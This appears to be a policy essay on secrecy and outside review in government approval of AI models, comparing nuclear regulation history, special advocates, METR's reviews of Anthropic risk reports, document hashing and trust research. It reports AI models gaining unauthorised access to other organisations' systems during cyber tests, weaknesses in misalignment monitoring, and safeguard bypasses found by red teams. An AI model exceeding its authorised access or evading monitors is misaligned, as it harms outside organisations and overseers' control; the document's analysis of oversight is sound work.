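If test results show that a model would be an attacker's best choice, a regulator that approves models before release can refuse or limit the release, which is better than hiding the score. If the model is already on the market, it makes sense to delay publishing the score briefly while the developer improves the safeguards. The delay achieves less for an open-weight model, because attackers can test their own copies.

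### An example of a public decision and its annex

In this example, a fictional regulator decides whether a fictional developer, Larkfield, may release a model called Heron 3. The riskiest fact in the public version of the decision is that one method of bypassing the safeguards still works. The regulator can publish this because only 40 vetted companies will have the model until Larkfield fixes the fault.

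| Part | Public decision | What the confidential annex contains |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Larkfield may give Heron 3 to 40 security companies now. It may release the model generally after meeting condition 1. | The companies' names and the results of their background checks |
| Tests in the law | A model needs approval if, with its safeguards off, it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. For general release, a skilled team must fail to get such help from the protected version in 100 hours. | Nothing |
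| Capability | With its safeguards off, Heron 3 broke into our test network in 6 of 20 attempts (95% confidence interval: 12% to 54%). No security staff were watching the network. Testers spent 300 hours improving the model's performance. | The network's design, the testers' methods and a log of each attempt |
| Safeguards | Three teams spent 100 hours each on the protected version. They found four ways past the safeguards, and Larkfield has fixed three. | All four methods and the teams' notes |
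| Model security | An outside auditor found that Larkfield meets the government standard for protecting models from theft. | The audit report |
| Conditions | 1. Larkfield must fix the fourth fault, and a new team must then fail to get past the safeguards in 100 hours. 2. Larkfield must log all use by the 40 companies and report serious misuse within 24 hours. 3. This approval ends after six months. | The patterns of use that trigger an alert |
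| Dissent | One of our five reviewers would have refused even limited release, because an employee of one of the companies could misuse the model. | The reviewer's comments on particular companies |
| Reasons | Heron 3 can help the companies find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. An employee could misuse it, as the reviewer says, but we expect the logs to reveal serious misuse quickly. We do not have the same confidence about the general public, so general release must wait. | An estimate of how soon attackers will have similar tools, with its sources |
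| What is missing | The annex has 64 pages: 41 contain hazardous information, 15 contain security details and 8 contain trade secrets. We have published a hash of the annex. We will describe the four faults in general terms 30 days after Larkfield fixes the last one, and we will review the remaining secrecy in six months. | The reason for withholding each passage |

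## Checking the evidence that stays secret

When part of an approval decision stays confidential, someone outside the agency may still be able to read it on the public's behalf. In NRC cases, an opponent's own lawyers and experts can sometimes read it under a protective order. If the government won't show opponents the evidence on any terms, the alternatives are a security-cleared advocate, an outside technical reviewer, a government-funded research centre, or the legislature and its auditors.

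### Security-cleared advocates

In Britain, a court can use a closed material procedure to hear evidence that one side may not see. The excluded party and their lawyers leave the room, and a special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, stays to argue for them. Parliament created the first such procedure in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled the year before, in *Chahal v. United Kingdom*, that a man facing deportation to India had no effective way to challenge the secret case against him.

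The government later wanted to use the procedure in ordinary lawsuits. Under the older rule, a court left secret evidence out of the case, so neither side could rely on it. In *Al Rawi v. Security Service* (2011), former Guantánamo Bay detainees sued over Britain's alleged role in their detention and mistreatment. The UK Supreme Court held that judges could not adopt a closed procedure in a damages claim without Parliament's authority. Parliament gave that authority in the Justice and Security Act 2013. A court may now allow a closed procedure if disclosure would damage national security and the procedure would help the court do justice fairly and effectively.

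A special advocate can argue that more of the evidence should be open, cross-examine witnesses in the closed session and challenge the government's conclusions. After seeing the secret material, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the excluded party, and the government can object. The party may still send the advocate written messages. Suppose that, according to a secret report on an AI model, a certain jailbreak never works. A researcher outside the case may have made it work by switching languages, but the advocate can't ask about it without revealing what is in the report.

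Courts can reduce this problem by requiring the government to disclose a summary. In *Secretary of State v. AF* (2009), the House of Lords held that the government must tell terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements, enough about the allegations for them to instruct their advocates effectively. That protection does not cover every civil case.

Canada adopted special advocates in 2008, after its Supreme Court ruled in *Charkaoui v. Canada* (2007) that a judge alone could not adequately test the secret evidence used to detain and deport non-citizens. Canadian advocates also need a judge's permission to communicate after seeing the evidence, but in *Canada v. Harkat* (2014) the court told judges to be generous in granting it. An older Canadian review body had let its security-cleared lawyers keep questioning the person concerned, as long as they did not reveal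 secrets. A government can therefore choose how much risk to accept, and could relax the restriction for AI evidence less sensitive than an informer's identity.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance, normally hears only from the government. Since 2015 it has had to appoint an outside adviser when a case raises a novel or significant legal question, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. The advisers can be lawyers or experts in communications technology. They have no client, so they can't lose contact with one, but there is also no client to appeal if the court ignores their advice.

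The outside adviser is the better model for AI, because most of the secret questions are technical and concern the whole public rather than one accused person. But advocates and advisers both need a judge or tribunal to persuade, and the US review of frontier models has neither.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

Technical reviewers can check secret evidence without a court if the developer gives them access. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, read confidential versions of several Anthropic risk reports in 2026. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined the company's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

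The reviewers based their work solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback and kept the same conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement therefore gives little reassurance about more capable models.

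The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of the public report alone would have been too optimistic. Anthropic may have withheld the examples for security rather than to protect its reputation, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. Without publishing the examples, METR could still tell the public that they had lowered its view of the monitoring.

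### More access and more redactions

METR (2026) had already found problems in an earlier Anthropic report in May. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. In March, METR (2026) had also reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. It read five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and assessed whether the redactions were justified. California's disclosure law does not require any such check.

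The next assessment, by METR, went further. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's access included interviews with researchers but no chance to try the unreleased models.

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The internal risk report | The private risk report, benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and interviews |
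| Anthropic's rights over the text | Veto or redact | Redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Main conclusion | Misalignment risk was probably low, but the report did not show this adequately | On well-specified tasks, models were probably improving about twice as fast as before |

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it made redactions to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see roughly where the gaps are, but they cannot check METR's estimate of the acceleration. That estimate was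 uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The confidential report also showed how a public summary can be accurate but leave out important doubts. As Brinsa recounts, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a doubling. It added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

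### Whether METR is independent enough

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

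The criticism about authority is the most serious. A bank cannot turn its supervisor away, but Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests for information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of four AI companies, acknowledges other limits on what METR could report, including that companies could leave silently and that the bar for contesting redactions was high. METR called for clearer disclosure standards.

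The social ties have not stopped METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic, though nobody can tell whether a more distant reviewer would have been harsher. A reviewer without authority can also make a company look harder at its own evidence. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling material for METR, the company noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

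### Federally funded research centres

A government could choose reviewers who do not depend on the developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes this for the classified US benchmark. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are private or university-run organisations that do long-term work for a government sponsor. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from AI developers. Federal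 agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

This would solve the problem of access better than METR's voluntary agreements do. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would be choosing and funding the assessors of its own agency's work. The NSA sponsors one candidate, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. The centre could catch technical errors, but it would be a poor choice to judge whether the NSA had set the threshold correctly. A centre with another sponsor would be better, especially if it could send its disagreements directly to Congress.

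### Legislators, inspectors general and auditors

Congress can demand evidence, hold closed hearings and change the law, but members who read classified files often cannot tell voters what is wrong. In May 2011, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he could not disclose the interpretation. Two years later, the public learned from documents leaked by Edward Snowden how the government was using the law to collect phone records.

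Both chambers of Congress have procedures for releasing classified information. In 2018, the House intelligence committee voted along party lines to use its procedure to publish a disputed memo about FBI surveillance. A committee can therefore also disclose information selectively for political reasons.

Inspectors general work inside agencies and investigate waste, abuse and broken rules. They can usually read internal records without suing for them, and they report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They could check whether officials applied the AI framework consistently and classified it properly. But they lack job security. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the notice to Congress that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued.

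The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, can test an agency's procedures as well as read its files. In 2007 its investigators invented a company and applied to the NRC for a licence to possess radioactive material. The NRC issued one within 28 days. The investigators then altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity and arranged to buy equipment containing the material, though they did not complete the purchase. Reading the NRC's procedures might never have revealed this weakness. The GAO could test the selection of trusted partners in a similar way, by seeking early access to a model for an invented company.

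The table compares these reviewers.

| Reviewer | Access to secret evidence | Independence | Power to object | Freedom to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special advocate | Evidence in the closed case | Represents the excluded party's interests, but a government law officer makes the appointment in Britain | Argues before a judge | Very little |
| Surveillance court adviser | Material relevant to the court's question | Chosen by the court | Argues before the court, with no right to appeal | Very little |
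| METR | What the developer agrees to share | Outside the company, but dependent on it for access | None | Publishes conclusions, subject to redaction |
| Research centre, as proposed | Classified tests and developers' models | Independent of developers, but not of the Defense Department | Advises the agency | Not settled |
| Congressional committee | Broad, though the executive may resist | Independent of the agency, but partisan | Can pass laws and cut budgets | Limited by classification |
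| Inspector general | Broad access to the agency's records | Can investigate its own agency, but the president can dismiss many of them | Recommends changes | Often publishes an edited report |
| GAO | Broad, but harder to obtain from intelligence agencies | Works for Congress | Recommends changes | Often publishes an edited report |

None of them has everything an AI review would need. METR has relevant skills and a record of publishing criticism, so the most useful reform would be to give a technical reviewer like METR a legal right to see the evidence. The reviewer should also be able to publish its disagreements, and an independent official should decide any dispute over redactions.

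### Releasing the evidence later

Some evidence only needs to stay secret for a while, and the public can check it afterwards. The US Federal Reserve, for example, announces each interest-rate decision the same day, publishes minutes three weeks later and releases full transcripts after about five years. An AI regulator could similarly publish its reasons on the day of the decision, its test results when similar models become common, and its internal discussions several years later.

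Evidence released after a model comes out cannot help anyone object beforehand, but the prospect of its release can still influence the decision if officials know that others will eventually compare their reasons with the evidence. The delay has to be short enough for officials to care about the result. Under the 2009 order on classification, officials who cannot set an earlier date for declassification normally choose ten years, and they can choose up to 25 for sensitive information. By then, an AI model would be long obsolete and most of the officials would have left.

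Officials can also keep postponing a release. In 1992, Congress required the government to release all its records on President Kennedy's assassination by October 2017, unless the president certified that disclosure would cause serious harm. Presidents Trump and Biden both allowed delays, and the government did not release most of the remaining records until March 2025. An AI law could make the release automatic unless an outside body agreed to extend the secrecy and published its reasons.

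### What a document fingerprint proves

A delayed release is only useful if nobody has changed the documents in the meantime. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, like those in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws, can reveal such changes. The same file always gives the same short string of characters, and with a sound method, nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or create a different file with the same string. Under SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop added it begins ef537f25.

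Suppose the regulator in the Heron 3 example publishes the fingerprint of its confidential annex on the day it approves the model. Two years later, a judge orders the annex's release.

| Question | What the fingerprint shows |
|---|---|
| Did someone later change "6 of 20 attempts" to "4 of 20"? | Yes, if they did, because the strings no longer match |
| Did the annex exist when the regulator announced its decision? | Yes, if the strings match |
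| Did the testers really make 20 attempts? | Nothing |
| Did they make 30 and leave out the ten most alarming? | Nothing, unless they had also committed to a complete log |
| Did the officials read the annex before deciding? | Nothing |

A dishonest regulator could also write two annexes, publish a fingerprint for each and later produce only the more convenient one. Regulators should therefore keep a public register that says what each fingerprint covers. A regulator that wants to release an annex a few pages at a time needs a separate fingerprint for each page, because removing even one word from a file changes its fingerprint.

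Short documents need extra protection. If a sealed page contained only "pass" or "fail", anyone could compute the fingerprint of each word and see which one matched. The regulator can prevent this by adding a long random string to the page before computing the fingerprint, and revealing that string when it releases the page.

A fingerprinting method can also become unsafe over time. In 2017, researchers at Google and a Dutch institute produced two different PDF files with the same fingerprint under an older method, SHA-1. A regulator that expects to keep evidence secret for many years could publish fingerprints made with two methods. It should also deposit a copy of the annex with a court or national archive, because a fingerprint cannot restore a destroyed file.

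## What secrecy costs in accountability and public trust

Secrecy can do harm long before anyone releases the evidence. Officials may make errors that nobody outside can catch, or favour some companies over others. Engineers and regulators elsewhere may miss lessons they could have used. The public may also stop trusting the agency, particularly if it learns that officials hid something. A single secret does not always cause all four harms. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) best-known secret probably deprived engineers of very little, but hiding it gave the agency's opponents a lasting grievance.

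### The accident study the AEC withheld

In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a study of the worst harm a reactor accident could do. It estimated up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. In 1964, Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update. The law that insured the nuclear industry against accidents was due to expire in 1967, and Congress had to decide whether to renew it.

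According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the NRC, the new results were much worse. Reactors had grown, and the scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory assumed that every safety system would fail. They projected $17 billion in damage. One early estimate was 45,000 deaths, but they left casualty figures out of their draft. A consulting firm could say only that the probability of such an accident was at most one in 500 per year of reactor operation. It thought the real risk was lower but had too little operating data to show it.

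AEC officials feared that opponents of nuclear power would use the damage figures. They could have produced lower figures by assuming that the safety systems worked, but then Congress might have asked why the industry needed the insurance. They dealt with the problem as follows:

- **December 1964:** Clifford Beck, who led the AEC's side of the work, proposed a short summary without numbers, with a technical report to follow months later.
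- **January 1965:** Beck discussed the drafts with a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, which urged the AEC not to publish the detailed results.
- **March 1965:** Commissioner John Palfrey argued for publication and warned that the agency would "look still worse" if it avoided it.
- **June 1965:** The AEC sent Congress a two-page letter, which said that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 estimate but gave no figures.
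- **August to October 1965:** Palfrey, who had accepted the decision, told the activist David Pesonen that no new report existed or was planned. Pesonen then accused the AEC in *The Nation* of suppressing the study.

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the AEC released the drafts in 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue.

Congress extended the insurance law for ten years without the new estimate of $17 billion. The law provided $560 million of cover for each accident, about 3% of that amount. The secrecy probably did not change the vote, because the published 1957 estimate was already more than 12 times the cover. Walker also concludes that scientists and engineers lost no vital insights, since the update mostly confirmed that a larger reactor could do more damage if everything failed.

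The AEC had reason to fear publicity. Time magazine later judged that the 1957 figures had probably caused more disaffection with nuclear plants than any other argument critics made. A worst case is easy to quote without its probability, which in 1965 nobody could calculate reliably. But fear of the public's reaction is not a usual ground for confidentiality, and the AEC had already discussed the drafts with the industry. Walker calls the decision "inept as well as ill-advised". Too many people knew about the work for it to stay hidden, so the AEC ended up with bad publicity and a reputation for concealment.

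### The emergency-cooling hearings

The AEC's next secret concerned emergency cooling. If a large pipe broke and a reactor lost its cooling water, the AEC was relying on an emergency system to flood the core before the fuel melted. In late 1970 and early 1971, it tested the idea in Idaho on an electrically heated model. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core, according to the NRC's official short history.

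The test showed that the methods for predicting how real systems would behave were unreliable. It did not prove that those systems would fail, because the model's core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its congressional committee. In June 1971 it issued interim safety rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. William Cottrell, who ran the nuclear safety programme at the AEC's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told the agency that his staff worried the metal tubes around the fuel might become brittle even within the rules' temperature limit of 2,300°F.

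Critics attacked the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) interim rules on emergency core cooling, and the agency agreed to hold a public hearing, which began in January 1972. The participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four US reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974), a study for the coalition's technical advisers, the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes it as the first hearing at which the public could investigate how the AEC made its safety policy. The hearing took up 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The public learned that the agency's experts disagreed about the interim rules, and opponents accused the AEC of stifling a dissenting staff witness.

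The final rule made what the NRC calls small but important changes. It lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F, which suggests that the Oak Ridge staff were at least partly right. The AEC had adopted the higher limit despite its own researchers' doubts, then tightened it after outsiders questioned the experts. This is the best evidence from the period that secrecy can protect an error, but the AEC had always described the first rules as interim and might have tightened them anyway.

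The disagreement did not show that existing plants were too dangerous to run. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued to shut down 20 of them, alleging that the AEC had ignored both its advisory committee and the heads of its own cooling research (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973). The AEC answered that none of the experts he relied on supported a shutdown. In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal to close the plants, reasoning that if critical testimony could force plants to close, an agency could never examine stricter rules without putting its existing ones in doubt. That is a good reason not to treat every published dissent as proof of danger, since doing so would discourage officials from asking for dissent.

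### Why Congress abolished the AEC

In 1974 Congress split the AEC into the NRC and a separate agency for energy research. The cooling dispute was one of many causes. By mid-1971 the AEC had also lost public confidence over the warm water that plants discharged, its radiation limits and its defeat in the *Calvert Cliffs* case. It then had to abandon a nuclear waste site in Kansas that it had announced without thorough geological studies. The Vietnam War had made many Americans distrust government.

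The timing makes it unlikely that secrecy was decisive in the AEC's breakup. Critics had objected for years that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power. Wellock reports that Congress and the White House were already considering proposals to break up the AEC before the hearings began, and the accident study did not come out until 1973. After the oil embargo of 1973–1974, President Nixon asked for a new agency, partly to license reactors faster.

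Concealment hurt the AEC mostly because it supported the charge that the agency had a conflict of interest. By hiding bad test results while promoting reactors, the AEC appeared to put promotion first. During the hearings, even members of the congressional committee friendly to the AEC expressed interest in breaking up the agency. Congress might well have split the AEC even if it had been more candid, but the agency would have been easier to defend.

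The AEC tried to repair its reputation with a new accident study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Experts had long assumed that the chance of a meltdown was about one in a million per reactor each year. The draft, published in 1974, put it at about one in 17,000. The analysis itself exposed this error, so an agency could have found it in secret. But after the NRC published the final version in 1975, reviewers complained that its summary compared well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, with very uncertain nuclear ones. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. Outsiders could not correct the 1965 study because it was unpublished.

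### The Energy Department's unpublished reactor rules

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to approve at least three experimental reactors, with the goal of starting them by July 4, 2026. The NRC had only a consulting role, according to NPR (2025). The department regulates its own reactors partly through internal directives called orders. It can change these orders without asking for public comment, but it had historically posted them online.

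NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (January 2026) revealed that the department had rewritten more than a dozen of these orders and shared them with the companies in the programme but not with the public. The new versions were about 750 pages shorter, a cut of roughly two-thirds.

| Subject | Earlier orders | Rewritten orders |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Seven directives, over 500 pages | One order of 23 pages |
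| Radiation exposure | Keep doses as far below the legal limit as reasonably achievable | Principle removed |
| Critical safety systems | An engineer responsible for each one | Requirement removed |
| Radioactive discharges into non-federal sewers | Prohibited, with limited exceptions | "Should be avoided" |

The department said it had removed unnecessary burdens without jeopardising safety, and had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to develop the rules. But the copies NPR obtained were marked "Approved" and had no draft marking. The department also said it expected to publish the orders later in the year.

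The Department of Energy published its rewritten nuclear safety rules about a month after NPR reported on them, and told NPR so in reply to a freedom-of-information request, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). NPR's reporting may have hastened publication. By then two companies, Antares and Radiant, had announced that they had completed a preliminary safety analysis with the department, so companies had begun to rely on the rules before the public saw them.

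Cutting pages from the rules does not by itself make a reactor less safe. Kathryn Huff, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear energy office until 2024, agreed that the old principle on radiation exposure was worth reconsidering. But she wanted public discussion of the weaker environmental protections, and asked why the department could show the rules to companies but not to everyone. Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the AI review framework raises the same question.

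Outside readers found problems that the department could have considered earlier. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, warned that a company following the softer wording on sewers might break the Clean Water Act. In *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, a statement for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lyman (2026) objected that the new standards were vague and hard to enforce. The department did not need secrecy to move quickly. It also wanted to relax some worker-safety rules for the same programme, and the law required it to publish that proposal first because those rules were federal regulations.

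### Favouritism and missed lessons

The Energy Department and the AEC both gave companies information that they withheld from the public. This unequal access makes favouritism easier, but neither case shows that officials gave a company an approval it did not deserve. There is also no public evidence that the US government has chosen trusted partners for AI models unfairly. Secrecy makes favouritism hard to prove, though, so the lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring.

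Government purchasing provides better evidence because researchers can compare millions of decisions. In a 2020 study, Monika Bauhr, Jenny de Fine Licht and two colleagues examined more than 3.5 million European public contracts from 2006 to 2015. More transparent tenders had a lower risk of corruption, judged by signs such as a single bidder. Most of the benefit came from information published before the award. For AI models, this suggests publishing the criteria for trusted partners before officials choose any.

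The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is the clearest nuclear example of a missed lesson. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and sharply reduced the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Nobody had classified the information, but secrecy does the same harm as this failure to share it, because it also keeps operators from learning from accidents at other plants.

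### Experiments on openness and trust

Experiments give only limited support to the idea that openness makes people trust a government more. In 2013, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and three colleagues published three experiments from the Netherlands and three matching ones from South Korea. Transparency had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. In an earlier Dutch experiment, Grimmelikhuijsen showed people the minutes of a local council. Those who got fuller information thought the council less competent than people who read nothing, while those who got only restricted information thought it less honest. A heavily redacted decision on an AI model could likewise make the government seem less honest.

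In a 2014 study closer to the choice between a hearing and written findings, de Fine Licht and three colleagues asked people to judge invented accounts of how a school had made a decision. Opening the whole process could make people more willing to accept the decision, but so could a careful explanation after a closed meeting. The open process did better only when those taking part in it deliberated almost ideally. This is encouraging for regulators that publish reasons without holding a hearing, though a dispute at a school is much less frightening than a nuclear accident. In another experiment that year, with 1,032 participants, de Fine Licht found that transparency did less for public acceptance when decisions involved trade-offs with human life and well-being, as safety approvals do.

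Newer studies also find that the type of disclosure matters. In 2023 Grimmelikhuijsen tested reactions to decisions made with algorithms, including a refused visa. Explaining the decision raised trust more than giving people access to the algorithm, but the effects varied with the kind of decision. A 2024 study of regulators by Grimmelikhuijsen and two colleagues found that targeted transparency modestly raised trust in the regulated industries, but only in some circumstances.

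These experiments mostly measure how people react to a short text. They show that publishing more documents will not reliably make an agency popular. They do not show that secrecy is harmless, because they cannot reproduce years of concealment followed by exposure, as happened with the AEC.

Openness should be judged by whether it helps outsiders tell a sound decision from a bad one, rather than by how popular it makes an agency. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that people should trust those who deserve it and not those who don't. If an agency does poor work, publishing its reasons should make people trust it less. Officials can also win trust they have not earned. In a 2020 experiment in Israel, Saar Alon-Barkat found that symbols such as logos and images could raise trust in a government message even when its arguments were unpersuasive. Most of this research,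 however, measures only how much people trust the government.

### What polls on AI can show

Americans had little confidence in either AI companies or the government before the secret review began. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. In a later Pew survey of 25 countries, published in October 2025, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI well and 47% did not.

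Most US adults also wanted outside checks on AI companies. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 72% thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety.

These polls can't show what secrecy has done to trust, because they all predate the executive order of June 2026. Even a later fall in trust would be hard to attribute to secrecy, since Americans have also had to worry about cyberattacks, jobs and the break-in by OpenAI's models that summer, and most have probably never heard of the review framework. A more useful survey would describe the same approval to two random groups, give only one of them the written reasons, and vary the quality of those reasons.

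### What confidentiality makes possible

People share some information only when they are promised confidentiality. In 1975 the US aviation regulator invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many did not trust an agency that could also punish them. NASA took over collecting the reports the next year. It removes names and other identifying details before putting reports in a public database, so others can learn from a mistake without knowing who reported it. NASA has received well over a million reports, which shows that people will admit a great deal to a body that protects them, though it does not prove that the system prevents accidents.

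After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and tells utility executives privately how their plants compare. The sociologist Joseph Rees argued in a 1994 book that embarrassment in front of their peers pushed executives to improve. US plants did become more reliable, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is hard to say how much the private ratings contributed.

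Voluntary AI testing depends on similar promises of confidentiality. If METR had insisted on publishing everything it saw, Anthropic might never have shown it the examples that lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring. This is a reason to keep confidential what a developer volunteers, but not the government's own rules.

Publicity can also make people less frank. In 1993, members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed then adopted a policy of publishing them after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members became less willing to voice disagreement after the change. In 2018, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat analysed the language of the transcripts and found that less experienced members prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more. The researchers concluded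 that the better preparation probably outweighed the conformity.

Disclosure may have less effect on officials' candor when it covers ordinary government records. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover studied Britain's freedom-of-information law in 2010 and found little evidence that officials had stopped giving frank advice or writing it down. The law had made the government more open and accountable, but it had not increased public trust.

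Rules that require officials to deliberate in public seem to do more harm. Since 1976 the Government in the Sunshine Act has required US agencies led by several members, such as the NRC, to open most of their meetings. A committee that reviewed the law in 1995 found that officials often avoided real discussion in those meetings and settled matters through their staff or by written vote. NRC commissioners cast many of their votes in writing, and the agency publishes many of these with the commissioners' comments, so the public can read why each commissioner agreed or disagreed even though it doesn't hear them discuss the matter.
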